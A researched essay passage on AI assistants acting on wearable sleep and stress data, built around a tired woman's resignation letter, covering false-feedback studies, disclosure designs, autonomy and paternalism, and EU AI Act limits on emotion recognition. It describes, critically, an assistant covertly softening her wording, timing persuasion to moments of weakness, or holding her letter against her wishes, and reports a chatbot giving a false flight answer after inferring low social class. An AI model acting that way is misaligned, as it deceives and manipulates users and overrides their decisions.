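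A larger experiment, *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), randomly assigned 63 people with insomnia to receive good or bad sleep feedback from a watch. By evening, those given bad feedback felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and sleepier (by 0.55) than those given good feedback. Their scores on a computerized vigilance test did not differ significantly (0.12 standard deviations), although a study of this size could have missed a modest effect.

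This result is relevant to the resignation letter. If the assistant tells the woman that she slept badly, she may doubt her judgment even if it is no worse than it was a minute earlier. She might then accept the suggestion to wait because she was told she slept badly, not because she is tired.

Neither experiment included people who received no report, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from bad scores making people feel worse and how much from good scores making them feel better. Semler and Harvey also excluded six people who hadn't believed the display, so their results apply to people who trust their device, and the effect on users in general may be smaller.

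### False reports about the heart

People will also revise their view of their own emotions to fit what a system tells them. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), 64 people saw feedback based on their skin conductance, which reflects arousal. The system described the signal as "stressed" to some people and as "alert and engaged" to others, while a third group saw it without a label. The labels changed how people said they felt. Participants could check the system against their own experience, but they still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgment because they thought it had privileged access to their emotions. A user who answers "yes, I suppose I am stressed" may therefore be repeating the assistant's guess, so asking for confirmation right after stating an inference is a poor test of its accuracy.

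Feedback may even affect pain and heart rate. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026) played heartbeat sounds to 34 people for a minute before giving them a small electric shock. When the sounds were faster than the person's real pulse, people rated identical shocks as more painful than when the sounds were slower. Their heart rates also fell slightly, as they tend to when people expect pain, though the evidence for this effect is weaker (p = 0.046) than the evidence about pain. Both effects were much smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with a sound that didn't resemble a heartbeat, which suggests that people were responding to a belief about their bodies and not just to a quick rhythm.

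False feedback can also calm people. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people preparing a speech felt a vibrating "heartbeat" 20 percent slower than their own. They were less anxious and had lower skin conductance than people who felt no vibration. For fear of heights, however, the review reports that the effect of a fast or slow heartbeat depended on how loud it was.

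These findings give device makers a motive to inflate scores, because a flattering score might improve a user's day. Garmin may already do this mildly, since Siepe and colleagues suspected that its scoring keeps the watch from labeling people as stressed too often. But someone who uses the score to decide whether to drive or train hard needs it to be accurate. Users who discover that a device inflates its scores also have little reason to believe a good score, even when it is accurate.

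### Who is harmed by an honest score?

Real feedback may do less harm than the false feedback in these experiments, because an accurate report of a short night often matches what people already know instead of contradicting their experience. But devices can misjudge a night's sleep by an hour or more, so some ordinary feedback is false too.

In *Wearable Stress Feedback in Daily Life* (2025), a University of Twente study, 26 people spent one week with a smartwatch that reported stress and one week without it. The watch had no significant effect on stress or health anxiety. In interviews, though, some said it helped them manage their day and others said it made them more anxious. Opposite reactions can cancel out in an average, and 26 people are too few to show how common each reaction is.

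Data that doesn't match how people feel can upset them, whether it looks better or worse than their mood. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) found that smartwatch data suggesting people were doing worse than they felt sometimes worried them, while data suggesting they were doing better cheered some of them up and left a few feeling that their bad mood had been dismissed. An assistant that says "your body looks calm today" to someone who has just described a terrible morning could therefore make them feel worse.

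One worry about telling people how they slept is orthosomnia, an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep that tracking devices often feed. Pham (2026), in *Orthosomnia*, explains that sleep comes partly from not trying, so a person who monitors every night and strives for a better score may become too tense to sleep. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* notes that an early description rested on three cases, that the few recent studies relied mainly on unvalidated questions, and that sleep tracking seems to have both good and bad effects.

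Healthy sleepers may be fairly resistant to bad news about their sleep. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, gave 54 of them a false good or poor sleep score. The poor score didn't make their minds more active at bedtime or worsen the sleep they reported. This was a pilot study that used a single score, and its result doesn't contradict the insomnia experiments, which measured how people felt during the day. But it fits the idea that people who already worry about sleep are more vulnerable to bad news about it. An assistant that comments on short nights would probably also give such news most often to people with insomnia.

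Whether feedback helps may depend on guidance. In *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, researchers randomly assigned 113 people with insomnia symptoms to receive either five weeks of real data from a Fitbit and a headband, with help interpreting it, or general education about sleep. The group that received the data and help ended with milder insomnia symptoms. The trial can't separate the effect of the data from that of the help, so it doesn't support an assistant that shows people a score without guidance.

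### Asking what happened

A device can also ask people about what it has inferred. Neupane, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested this with 122 people over 100 days in *Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations*. When a smartwatch detected a change in pulse that might indicate stress, it waited until the episode was over and then asked the wearer whether they had been stressed. People chose one of five answers, from "not stressed" to "stressed". If they chose anything other than "not stressed" or "probably not stressed", the app asked for the likely cause. They could later edit any entry or mark it as private, and they received weekly charts of their own patterns.

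People answered 74 percent of the prompts, about four a day, without being paid to continue. They logged 11,222 causes of stress, including deadlines, heavy traffic and unpleasant conversations, which is information a sensor can't supply. One participant realized that deadlines were the biggest problem and tried to procrastinate less.

The answers also show that an app that announced "you were stressed" after every one of these episodes would have been wrong much of the time. Even in the first week, the average rating was 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, slightly below "unsure". This somewhat understates the watch's accuracy, because the researchers deliberately asked about some episodes that the watch's software had rated as unlikely to be stress.

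Reported stress fell over the 14 weeks, by about 11 percent for intensity and 9.5 percent for frequency, according to the paper. The fitted average for intensity fell from 1.72 to 1.32, a drop of a tenth of the whole scale but nearly a quarter of the starting level. The study had no control group, so the logging may not have caused the decline. People often report fewer bad feelings as a study goes on. The trend remained after the researchers dropped the first week, but that only partly addresses the problem. People who found the app stressful could also have quit early.

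The question also wasn't entirely neutral, because when people described an episode, the app showed them its estimate of how likely they were to have been stressed. People readily adopt a system's label for their feelings, so the estimate may have influenced some answers. Hiding it until the person has answered would be an easy improvement. Semler and Harvey offer a hint that this could help, since they deliberately didn't ask participants how they had slept, to make the false scores more believable.

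### Five ways to disclose

The assistant could tell the woman with the ring about its use of her sleep data in several ways, or let her do without it:

| Form of disclosure | What it could look like for the letter |
|---|---|
| General notice | At setup: "This assistant may use your sleep data to adapt its replies." |
| Label on an adapted reply | Under the draft: "This version takes last night's sleep record into account." |
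| Record she can inspect and correct | A page listing "about 4 hours asleep, from your ring" and "suggested waiting", each with a button to correct it or switch it off |
| Question | "Do you want to send this now, or read it again tomorrow?" |
| Mode without sensing | The assistant handles the letter without any data from the ring |

A *general notice*, such as OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT uses connected data "when relevant", is the easiest to provide and probably the weakest. The woman might read it in January and not realize in June that it applied to her letter.

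Even a notice that stays on the screen may not protect people much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it didn't reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The results are still consistent with a small benefit, up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The chatbot didn't use bodily data, but the pattern resembles Wei and colleagues' result, in which people thought less of the chatbot after the announcement and may have been just as easily persuaded.

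A more specific option is a *label on each adapted reply*, so that she learns sleep data may have affected this draft while she can still do something about it. But specific warnings can also fail. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people pop-up warnings alongside political ads tailored to their personality, and the tailored ads kept their persuasive advantage.

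One reason may be that a label doesn't show what the person would otherwise have seen. If the assistant softened two sentences, the woman needs to see the originals. The assistant could offer to write the reply again without the sleep record and show her both versions. Some differences would be accidental, because language models vary from one attempt to the next, but she could at least choose the version she prefers.

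The software around the model should produce the label, because models are unreliable at explaining their own replies. Wei and colleagues recommend logging which signals the model received, when it received them and which instructions for adapting were active. They also advise describing this flow of data instead of presenting an uncertain guess about the person's state. That advice eases the conflict between being honest and avoiding harm. The label "This reply used your sleep record" is true and lets her decide how she feels, without offering a guess such as "you are exhausted" that she might adopt. She could still open the details to see how many hours she slept.

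An *inspectable record* goes further by letting people change what the system assumes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for an open-source chatbot. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the model's internal estimate of a user's age, gender, education and social class. A panel beside the chat showed each estimate with a confidence percentage. Users could correct an estimate, and the chatbot then answered again as if the correction were true.

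When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. A label saying "adapted to your background" would not have revealed that this answer was false. The 19 people who tried the panel liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control, but most had a background in science or technology. The panel also did not cover tiredness or stress, which change much faster than education.

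People will need the correction button. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), participants saw an automatic analysis of the emotions in their messages, and several said it didn't match what they felt. Their writing also changed, possibly because they were trying to make their feelings clearer to the system. The woman with the ring might likewise start writing calmer letters to avoid delays, and the assistant could then infer less from her words.

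More detail isn't always better. Older adults in *Wearing Trust* (2026) took dense charts and frequent updates as signs that a device was capable. One preferred a watch with many graphs to one that showed only heart rate, but admitted, "I can't really explain what they mean". In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) found that explaining how an emotion detector worked made it seem more accurate to some users and less accurate to others. A short record in plain words, with the source of each item and a way to correct it, would probably help the woman more than a dashboard of her night's data.

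A *question* avoids telling her how she feels, unless it contains the verdict, as "You seem exhausted, so do you want to wait?" does. The version in the table is better, but if the assistant asks it only after short nights, the sleep data has changed how it treats her without her knowing. Once she notices the pattern, she will be able to tell from the question that the ring recorded a bad night. The assistant could add a "Why are you asking?" button, or it could ask before every resignation, in which case there would be no inference to disclose.

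The last option is a *mode without sensing*, which she should be able to turn on during the conversation without losing the rest of the service. Wei and colleagues argue that this mode must remove the instructions for adapting as well as the data. In their preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation twice as often when the chatbot had the instructions but no data as when it had neither. If a developer disconnected the ring but left in an instruction to be careful with tired users, the assistant might start guessing from the wording of the letter whether she was too tired to resign, even though she believed she had switched the feature off.

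## Does acting on inferred states support or undermine autonomy?

An assistant that responds to a user's short night of sleep supports her autonomy if it helps her carry out a plan that she made and can still change. It undermines her autonomy if it serves someone else's goal, or if it steers her in a way she would reject if she noticed. Telling her about the sleep data isn't enough to protect her autonomy, because the assistant can do that and still override her decisions.

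Autonomy is, roughly, a person's capacity to direct their life by aims and reasons they accept as their own. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what that requires, and the answer affects what an assistant may do.

### What autonomy can mean

*'My Fitbit Thinks I Can Do Better!'* (Owens and Cribb, 2017) contrasts two philosophical accounts of autonomy. On a *procedural* account, autonomy depends on how a person reaches a decision. The best-known version comes from Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish not to want it. On his account, people act autonomously when they act on the desires they endorse on reflection. A smoker who thinks it over and decides to keep smoking is therefore as autonomous as one who decides to quit.

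A person may endorse a desire that another party planted, so some philosophers, including John Christman, also ask whether the person would accept how the desire came about. This question matters when an assistant talks to someone every day for months, because the assistant could shape what that person wants.

*Relational* accounts, which grew largely out of feminist ethics, start from the fact that people form and pursue their aims among other people and under particular social conditions. Owens and Cribb use a demanding version that also requires real opportunities to act. A person may decide after careful thought to cook healthier food but lack the money, time or kitchen to do it. This person is autonomous on the procedural account but lacks something important that the demanding relational account requires.

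Self-determination theory, a psychological theory developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, defines autonomy as the need to experience one's actions as willingly one's own. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require independence, since people can follow advice willingly. The theory distinguishes motives by how far people have made them their own. Someone may exercise because an insurer pays them, because they would feel guilty otherwise, or because they value being fit. The theory treats guilt as a form of pressure even though it comes from within. Researchers can use questionnaires to measure how autonomous people feel, which makes the theory useful in trials. Its weakness is that people can feel autonomous even when they are being misled.

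### One step counter, different verdicts

Owens and Cribb take their title from an essay by the humorist David Sedaris about wearing a Fitbit. In the first weeks, when Sedaris returned to his hotel with 12,000 steps, he would go out for another 3,000 because, he wrote, his Fitbit thought he could do better.

Suppose Sedaris's device had sent him a message one evening that he was 3,000 steps short. On the procedural account, the message supported his autonomy if he wanted, on reflection, to be more active. On the relational account, it also matters whether he could go out. Sedaris had a free evening, but the same message might reach someone who is about to start a night shift or who doesn't feel safe walking after dark. Owens and Cribb warn that people who can't act on such prompts may become anxious and blame themselves. On the psychological account, the message helped if he went out because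 he values walking, but it put pressure on him if he went out to escape a feeling of failure.

Sedaris eventually reached 60,000 steps a day, or about 25 miles. When his Fitbit died, he felt a great sense of freedom, but walking soon seemed pointless without a count, and he ordered a replacement five hours later. At every stage, his record would have shown a user who responded eagerly to prompts, so a designer can't treat a high response rate as evidence of autonomy.

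Schmietow and Marckmann describe how claims about autonomy have widened in mobile health, and propose a continuum from patient autonomy to user autonomy to better health literacy and beyond. The continuum is useful for checking advertising claims, because evidence that a product supports one kind of autonomy doesn't show that it supports another. A sleep chart might teach the woman with the ring a lot about her sleep without giving her any more control over the working hours that disrupt it.

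### The case for stepping in

People often fail to do what they have resolved to do, and help is most useful just before they fail. *Personalised context-aware digital health interventions* (Simons, Ligtenberg and colleagues) describes an app for people quitting smoking. The app identifies places where a person is likely to smoke, such as a pub or a friend's house, and offers support suited to that place when the person arrives. On the procedural account, this helps the person act on a desire they endorse rather than one they would prefer not to have.

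However, the system has to identify which desire that is. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to people requires precise knowledge of their goals and traits. A phone can detect that its owner has entered a pub, but not that the owner decided last week to stop trying to quit. The help also has to work, because a prompt that doesn't help people reach their goals gives them no more control over their lives. Trials so far have given little reason to think that sensors find better moments for reducing stress, and Owens and Cribb cite research in which wearables seemed to offer no advantage over a standard weight-loss program.

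A second argument is that sensors can free people to think about other things by collecting data they would otherwise have to log themselves. Self-tracking is tedious, and Simons and colleagues note that people find logging their food cumbersome and often leave gaps.

People who no longer keep the record themselves are less likely to notice what the system does with it. They also give up some privacy. Simons and colleagues say it isn't clear how much data people would share in exchange for more personal support, and suggest keeping the data and calculations on the phone. That would reduce the risk to privacy, but an assistant running entirely on the woman's phone could still talk her out of resigning.

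The third argument is that an assistant can carry out a commitment its user made in advance. Some people already choose apps that charge them for missing a goal. An assistant could do something more precise, such as holding back certain kinds of messages on certain kinds of mornings. This is the best argument for acting on an inferred state, because the user both chooses the goal and authorizes the interference. It doesn't settle what should happen if she changes her mind.

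### Steering that adjusts itself

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the *nudge*, a way of presenting options that predictably changes behavior without forbidding anything or significantly changing people's financial incentives. Putting fruit in front of the cake in a cafeteria is a nudge. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that personal data turns this mild technique into a powerful one. Unlike a speed hump, which is the same for every driver, Google Maps calculates a new route from the car's new position and live traffic data when a driver ignores its suggestion.

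Yeung calls such data-driven steering a *hypernudge*. The system changes what people see in response to their own behavior and to trends across the population, and its designer can keep the data for other uses. If the woman dismissed a remark about her sleep at eight o'clock, such an assistant could try another wording at nine, chosen because it had stopped other tired people from sending similar letters.

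Yeung objects that companies may steer people for bad reasons, using algorithms that users can't inspect. Yeung also argues that even a well-intentioned nudge, if it exploits a weakness in people's thinking, bypasses their reasoning and so fails to respect their ability to decide for themselves. Scale makes these problems worse. Facebook, for example, altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them at the time, to test whether emotions spread between people.

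Defenders can reply that a well-timed prompt doesn't have to bypass a person's reasoning. "Your contract requires a month's notice" gives the woman a reason to weigh, regardless of how the assistant chose the moment. People may also want to be steered, as most drivers do when they open a map. Personalization can also be gentler than a measure that applies to everyone, since a speed hump, as Yeung points out, slows ambulances too.

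Adaptive prompts in mobile health have had small effects, so the evidence there also doesn't support Yeung's description of hypernudges as extremely powerful. But those prompts were short messages, and the experiment with hidden heart rate sensing suggests that a chatbot that argues may be far more persuasive.

Thaler has proposed that a good nudge should be transparent, easy to opt out of, and likely to make the person better off. The first two conditions are harder to meet when an assistant continually adjusts its reminders. A user can decline a fixed reminder because she knows what it is, but if the assistant keeps changing the wording and timing, she may not know what she would be declining.

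### When help becomes paternalism

Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, starts from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because one believes this will benefit them. Software has no beliefs or intentions, so Kühler adapts the definition to cover software that pursues a goal set by its programmers, such as better health.

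Kühler argues that the AI system itself is then the paternalist. A reviewer objected that the paternalist might instead be, for example, the insurer that makes people use the app. Kühler replies that when parents tell an older child to watch a younger one, the older child becomes a paternalist too, but the parents remain paternalists. This analogy partly supports the reviewer, though, because the parents remain responsible, and software can't answer for its conduct even to the extent that a child can. If an assistant holds back a letter, the company that built it should have to justify that.

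Kühler argues that people who choose to install an app can still complain of paternalism, because consent to an app in general isn't consent to each influence it has. You could let a friend advise you about everyday decisions and still object if the friend hid good options from you because those options might harm you. A diet app does something similar if it leaves certain foods out of its suggestions without telling you.

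Two distinctions help separate acceptable from unacceptable paternalism. *Soft* paternalism means interfering only to check whether a person is deciding autonomously, or to help them do so. In John Stuart Mill's example, you may stop someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge and warn them, but if they understand the danger and still want to cross, you have to let them. *Hard* paternalism would mean keeping them off the bridge anyway. The second distinction is between *weak* paternalism, which means questioning only a person's means, and *strong* paternalism, which means questioning their ends. Kühler's example of the weak kind is a friend who orders you a taxi because the bus will make you late for a concert. It would be strong paternalism if the friend kept you from the concert because it would waste your time.

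An assistant that asks the woman whether she knows about the notice period is practising soft, weak paternalism. If it presses her to stay in the job, it is questioning her goals. The harder problem is checking whether she is deciding autonomously. Kühler finds it hard to imagine how a health app could do this, and a ring certainly can't. Sleeping four hours doesn't make someone unable to decide. Parents of newborns and nurses on night shifts make binding decisions all the time, and nobody else has the right to postpone those decisions.

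Kühler doesn't reject all AI paternalism. An app that discovers a likely food intolerance can help its user make a better-informed choice about what to eat. But the app has to give reasons its users can understand, or they may come to follow it blindly and lose the habit of deciding for themselves. An accurate reminder that a user regretted the last two angry emails she sent after short nights gives her something to think about, while a readiness score of 3 out of 10 does not.

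### Is hidden influence always a loss of autonomy?

In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that covertly subverts another person's power to decide. They argue that information technology makes manipulation easier and may make its effects more debilitating. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they treat the resulting loss of autonomy as a harm to society as well as to individuals.

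Under their definition, the assistant manipulates her if it waits for a morning when the data suggests she will give in easily and then mentions her pension, because it influences her decision covertly. If it softens two sentences in her letter without telling her, it may leave her decision to resign untouched, but it sends words she didn't choose. That is closer to forgery, and good intentions don't excuse either act.

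*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that they are too quick to infer a loss of autonomy from manipulation. A person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and researchers need evidence that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Suppose the assistant tells the woman about her pension at a moment chosen for its effect, and she checks the figures and decides for good reasons to wait until March. The assistant has treated her badly, but she may still have decided autonomously.

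Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. Whether the assistant may act covertly depends on how it treats the user, not on whether she ends up less autonomous. How much damage covert influence does is an empirical question. Researchers could study it by later telling a random half of participants how a system had influenced them, then asking everyone whether they would reverse their decision. If those who knew were much more likely to reverse it, the influence had probably worked in a way they did not endorse. If they were not, the result would be less informative, because people tend to find reasons for what they have already done.

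### Whose business is her decision?

Some interference is wrong because of who interferes. Philosophers distinguish *informational privacy* (control over who knows things about you) from *decisional privacy* (control over who may take part in your decisions). The woman's partner can reasonably comment on her resignation, but if her email provider did so, she might tell it that the decision was none of its business, even if the comment was sensible and she felt free to ignore it.

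The two kinds of privacy are connected because an assistant uses data to intervene in a decision, and the user's response gives it more data for the next intervention. She might have agreed to share her sleep record so that the assistant could answer questions about it, but that doesn't obviously mean she agreed to let it influence her career decisions.

One reply is that she gets help in exchange and can stop using the assistant if she dislikes the arrangement. This is persuasive when people have a real choice. But Owens and Cribb point out that some insurers reward customers for wearing trackers and that more employers are using them with staff. Someone who needs the reward, or whose manager expects participation, can't easily opt out.

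Commercial health apps add another difficulty, because they can present an offer as health advice. After a short night, the assistant might show the woman some tips on sleep and, just below them in the same style, a course that costs $40. She is thinking about her health, so she may not examine the offer as she would an ordinary advertisement. She might want the course only because the app showed it when she felt guilty, and she might never learn that a free one exists. Relevant offers can also be useful, and she may be glad she bought the course. A company that believes its offer is useful can label it clearly and show it at a time that doesn't depend on how tired she is.

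It therefore matters who sets the goal, even when the goal sounds harmless. Kühler notes that programmers define what counts as health, and that health is only one part of a good life. Owens and Cribb worry that users absorb the values of medicine and the fitness industry from their trackers. An assistant designed to keep its users calm and rested will tend to treat a furious letter as a symptom, though for the woman, leaving may be worth a few bad nights.

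### What consent can and can't do

Yeung doubts that consent can make hypernudging legitimate. She cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they accept. Simplifying the policies doesn't solve the problem, because a short notice leaves out what people need to know and a full one overwhelms them. Companies also later find uses for the data that nobody could have described at the start. If the woman connected her ring to ChatGPT in January, the terms she agreed to had changed by July.

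Yeung adds that people who agree to share data don't waive their right not to be deceived. To waive it, they would have to consent specifically to the technique itself. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays the healthier food more prominently because many customers want help choosing it. The sign would make the nudge more honest and probably less effective.

These criticisms are strongest against broad consent to unspecified uses and weaker against a single rule that the user writes herself, such as "If I've slept less than five hours, hold any resignation until the next day." She can easily understand the rule and imagine when it will apply. It also passes the cafeteria test, because the delay works even though she knows about it. But Yeung's deeper worry still applies, that technology shapes the people who consent to it. If the assistant suggested the rule, or has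 spent a year treating her as someone who can't trust herself when tired, her agreement is weaker evidence of what she wants.

### What users ask for

People who might use such systems seem to want explanations and the option to refuse. In *I Don't Like Being Told Just What to Do* (the title continues "I Need to Know Why"), Ulloa, Kamali and colleagues interviewed 20 pregnant people about an imagined system, LUCA, that would predict their stress a day ahead and try to prevent it. The interviews used five illustrated stories about LUCA and a pregnant woman named Aria.

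Participants were interested in designs that let them engage flexibly and helped them understand how the system worked. They also wanted to see that it was learning from them as they learned from it, and wanted it to distinguish non-adherence from non-compliance. Ulloa and colleagues recommend supporting autonomy by allowing people not to comply. An assistant could do this by recording whether a user forgot a suggestion or rejected it. If it counts both as failures, it may respond to a considered refusal by repeating the suggestion more insistently.

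The participants were reacting to drawings, and 20 people are too few to show what most users want. People who ask for explanations in an interview may also skip them when they're busy. Even so, the request for reasons fits Kühler's argument that software can support autonomy only if people can understand its advice.

Studies rarely seem to record young people having much influence over the systems built for them. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 just-in-time adaptive interventions for people aged 10 to 25. Most relied on users' reports of their own behavior, and the interventions typically responded when symptoms passed a threshold. The reviewers had planned to examine ethical questions and the involvement of young people, but the studies reported too little about either for a structured comparison. Readers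 therefore can't tell who chose the goals and thresholds, though researchers may have involved young users without reporting it.

Guan and colleagues involved 12 young people in conducting their review. Seven were coauthors, including the lead author, and five others examined the extracted data and discussed whether the interventions fitted their lives. They included medical students and policy advocates, so they may not represent the views of a 14-year-old with depression. Involving teenagers is especially important because they are still working out which goals are their own, and a system that steers them may also shape the values they later use to judge it.

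### The resignation letter, three ways

Whether the assistant may interfere with the letter depends heavily on what the woman told it beforehand. The table shows what the arguments above support in each case, assuming she dictates the letter after four hours of sleep and tells the assistant to send it.

| What she had told the assistant | Ask before sending | Hold the letter overnight | Soften the wording without telling her |
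|---|---|---|---|
| To delay such letters when she is tired | Yes | Yes, on the terms she chose | No |
| Nothing | Yes, once | Only if she agrees | No |
| Never to delay or question her messages because of her sleep | No | No | No |

Suppose a user has asked her assistant to delay sending a letter. Her request resembles what medical ethicists call a *Ulysses contract*, such as a request for treatment that a person expects to refuse during a future episode of mental illness. The term comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. On the procedural account of autonomy, holding the letter seems to respect a desire she endorsed, even if she is now shouting at the assistant to send it.

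The comparison has limits because Ulysses knew exactly what would change his mind and that the effect would pass. The woman made her rule in January, and since then her manager may have given her project to someone else. Her new instruction might come from tiredness, but it might equally come from news that would have changed her mind even after ten hours of sleep. A decision she made calmly isn't necessarily wiser if she knew less at the time. Her anger can also be an accurate response to how someone has treated her.

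Consent given when calm should therefore bind her only as far as she chose. If she asked for a delay, the assistant should remind her of that request, tell her it is holding the letter, and send it if she still insists. It should enforce a delay she cannot lift on the spot only if she explicitly asked for one. Even then, the delay needs a short fixed limit and an exception for deadlines such as her notice date. She should be able to cancel the rule for the future at any time. She can also send the letter from her email herself, so she remains free to resign even when the assistant withholds its help.

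A commitment that depends on a sensor can also be triggered by mistake. She promised to wait if she had slept less than five hours, but if the ring underestimates a night just over that cutoff, the assistant will enforce a promise that didn't apply. She could decide in January whether to rely on the ring's figure, her own report or both.

She had said nothing, which is neither permission nor refusal. Kühler's argument implies that she did not consent to a delay by connecting the ring. Mill's bridge example still supports asking her once, because the assistant may know something she has overlooked, such as the notice period. After she answers, the assistant should send the letter. Asking again in different words would pressure her, and a tired person may give in just to end the conversation.

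On the psychological account, the question should also leave the choice with her and not hint that she is unfit to make it. On the relational account, her circumstances matter too, and a question can't fix those. If she can't afford to be without a salary, or can't sleep because of unpaid overtime, help with finding another job or reading her contract may give her more real choice than a night's delay. The assistant can offer that help without trying to change her decision.

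**If she had forbidden delays**, the accounts largely agree that a delay would undermine her autonomy, because it would override her clear instruction and she would probably experience it as control. The ban should also cover subtler ways of using the sleep data to slow her down, such as a gentler tone meant to make her reconsider, because they would defeat its purpose.

The system should obey the ban even if she issued it at three in the morning, when she was tired and annoyed. If the company could set it aside for that reason, no instruction could limit the system, because it could always infer that she hadn't been herself. A company worried about hasty bans could ask her to confirm this one the next day and obey it in the meantime. The ban doesn't cancel any separate emergency rule she may have agreed to, such as one that notifies a trusted contact if she seems likely to harm herself.

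### When she and the ring disagree

Suppose the assistant mentions the short night and she replies that she slept well. The ring's estimate of her hours may be accurate, since people can misjudge their own sleep. It may also be wrong for a reason she knows, such as the ring slipping off her finger at 2 a.m. The assistant can mention the conflict once and let her correct the record.

The assistant wouldn't gain authority over her letter by being right about her sleep. A doctor may know far more than a patient about the risks of an operation, but the patient still decides whether to have it. Better sensors would likewise make the assistant's information more useful to her, but the decision about the letter would still be hers.

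The answer changes when other people are at risk. Kühler imagines a car that won't start if it detects that the driver is too tired or drunk to drive safely. The main reason to overrule the driver is the danger to everyone else on the road, and that reason doesn't apply to a decision that mostly affects the woman's own life. Her colleagues may have to cover her work after she resigns, but they have no right to stop her, even though she slept for only four hours.

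## Which inferences and uses does the law forbid, allow or require?

An employer in the European Union may not use an assistant to infer from a worker's pulse that she is unhappy, but the same ban doesn't cover inferring that she is tired. When she uses an assistant in her private life, a company may infer both if it tells her and handles her data lawfully. China requires providers of companion chatbots to respond when a user shows extreme distress, and some American states require a response to suicidal statements. None of these laws deals specifically with an assistant that holds back a letter because its user slept badly.

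### Tired is not an emotion in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines an *emotion recognition system* as an AI system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. *Biometric data* means personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The July 2026 amendment kept both definitions; Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows its changes.

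Recital 18 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, gives sadness, anger and shame as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system can still warn a pilot who is too tired to fly safely. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system therefore doesn't apply if the assistant infers from the ring's data that the woman is exhausted, but it probably does if the assistant infers that she is angry.

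Stress is harder to classify. Siepe and colleagues pointed out that the word can refer to a bodily response or to an experience, and only the experience looks like an emotion. A smartwatch maker could describe its stress score as a measure of physical strain, but an assistant that turned the score into "you seem upset" would be inferring an emotion. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises companies to check carefully whether an inferred state is an emotion or intention.

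The definition also depends on what a system is for, which under the Act is determined from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company could argue that a general assistant is for answering questions and carrying out tasks, even if the model reacts to a user's low mood. That argument would be much weaker if the company had told the assistant to infer the user's state and adjust its tone to match, as Wei and colleagues did in their persuasion experiment.

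A company might also argue that a night's average pulse isn't biometric data because it identifies nobody. EU data protection law limits the term to data that can identify a person, and under *Recital 14* of the EU AI Act, the Act's definition should be interpreted in light of that one. But the Act's own definition omits this requirement, and the recital lists emotion recognition as a use of biometric data. The Commission seems to take the broader view. Stephenson Harwood's *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations* reports that the Commission's July 2026 guidelines give a wearable that infers mood as an example.

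### What she writes and how she types it

Mood inferred from typed words falls outside the definition if the words aren't biometric data. In its February 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the Commission treats software that infers emotion from written text as outside the ban, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). But the Commission counts keystroke patterns as biometric data, as the law firm Freshfields explains. At work, an assistant could therefore infer anger from the sentence "I have had enough of this place", but not from how fast someone typed it.

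The woman with the ring dictates her letter. Her case falls between the two because a transcript is text, but her tone of voice is a physical characteristic. A developer could stay within what the law permits by giving the model only a transcript of the recording. That is harder with a model that processes sound directly.

The ban prohibits using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education, and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission reads it as covering only inferences from biometric data, a limit it takes from the definition of emotion recognition. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could disagree.

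The reasons for the ban support both a narrow and a broad reading of it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 44* cites doubts about the science, limited reliability and the risk of discrimination, and it discusses systems that use biometric data. This supports the Commission's view that the ban doesn't cover text. So does the practical worry that a ban covering text could prohibit a tool that tells people when a draft email sounds rude. But the recital also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which doesn't depend on the type of data used. An employer that scans messages for signs of unhappiness could learn more about its staff than one that measures their pulse, because the messages also reveal what they are unhappy about.

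### The ban at work

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce it since August 2 of that year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

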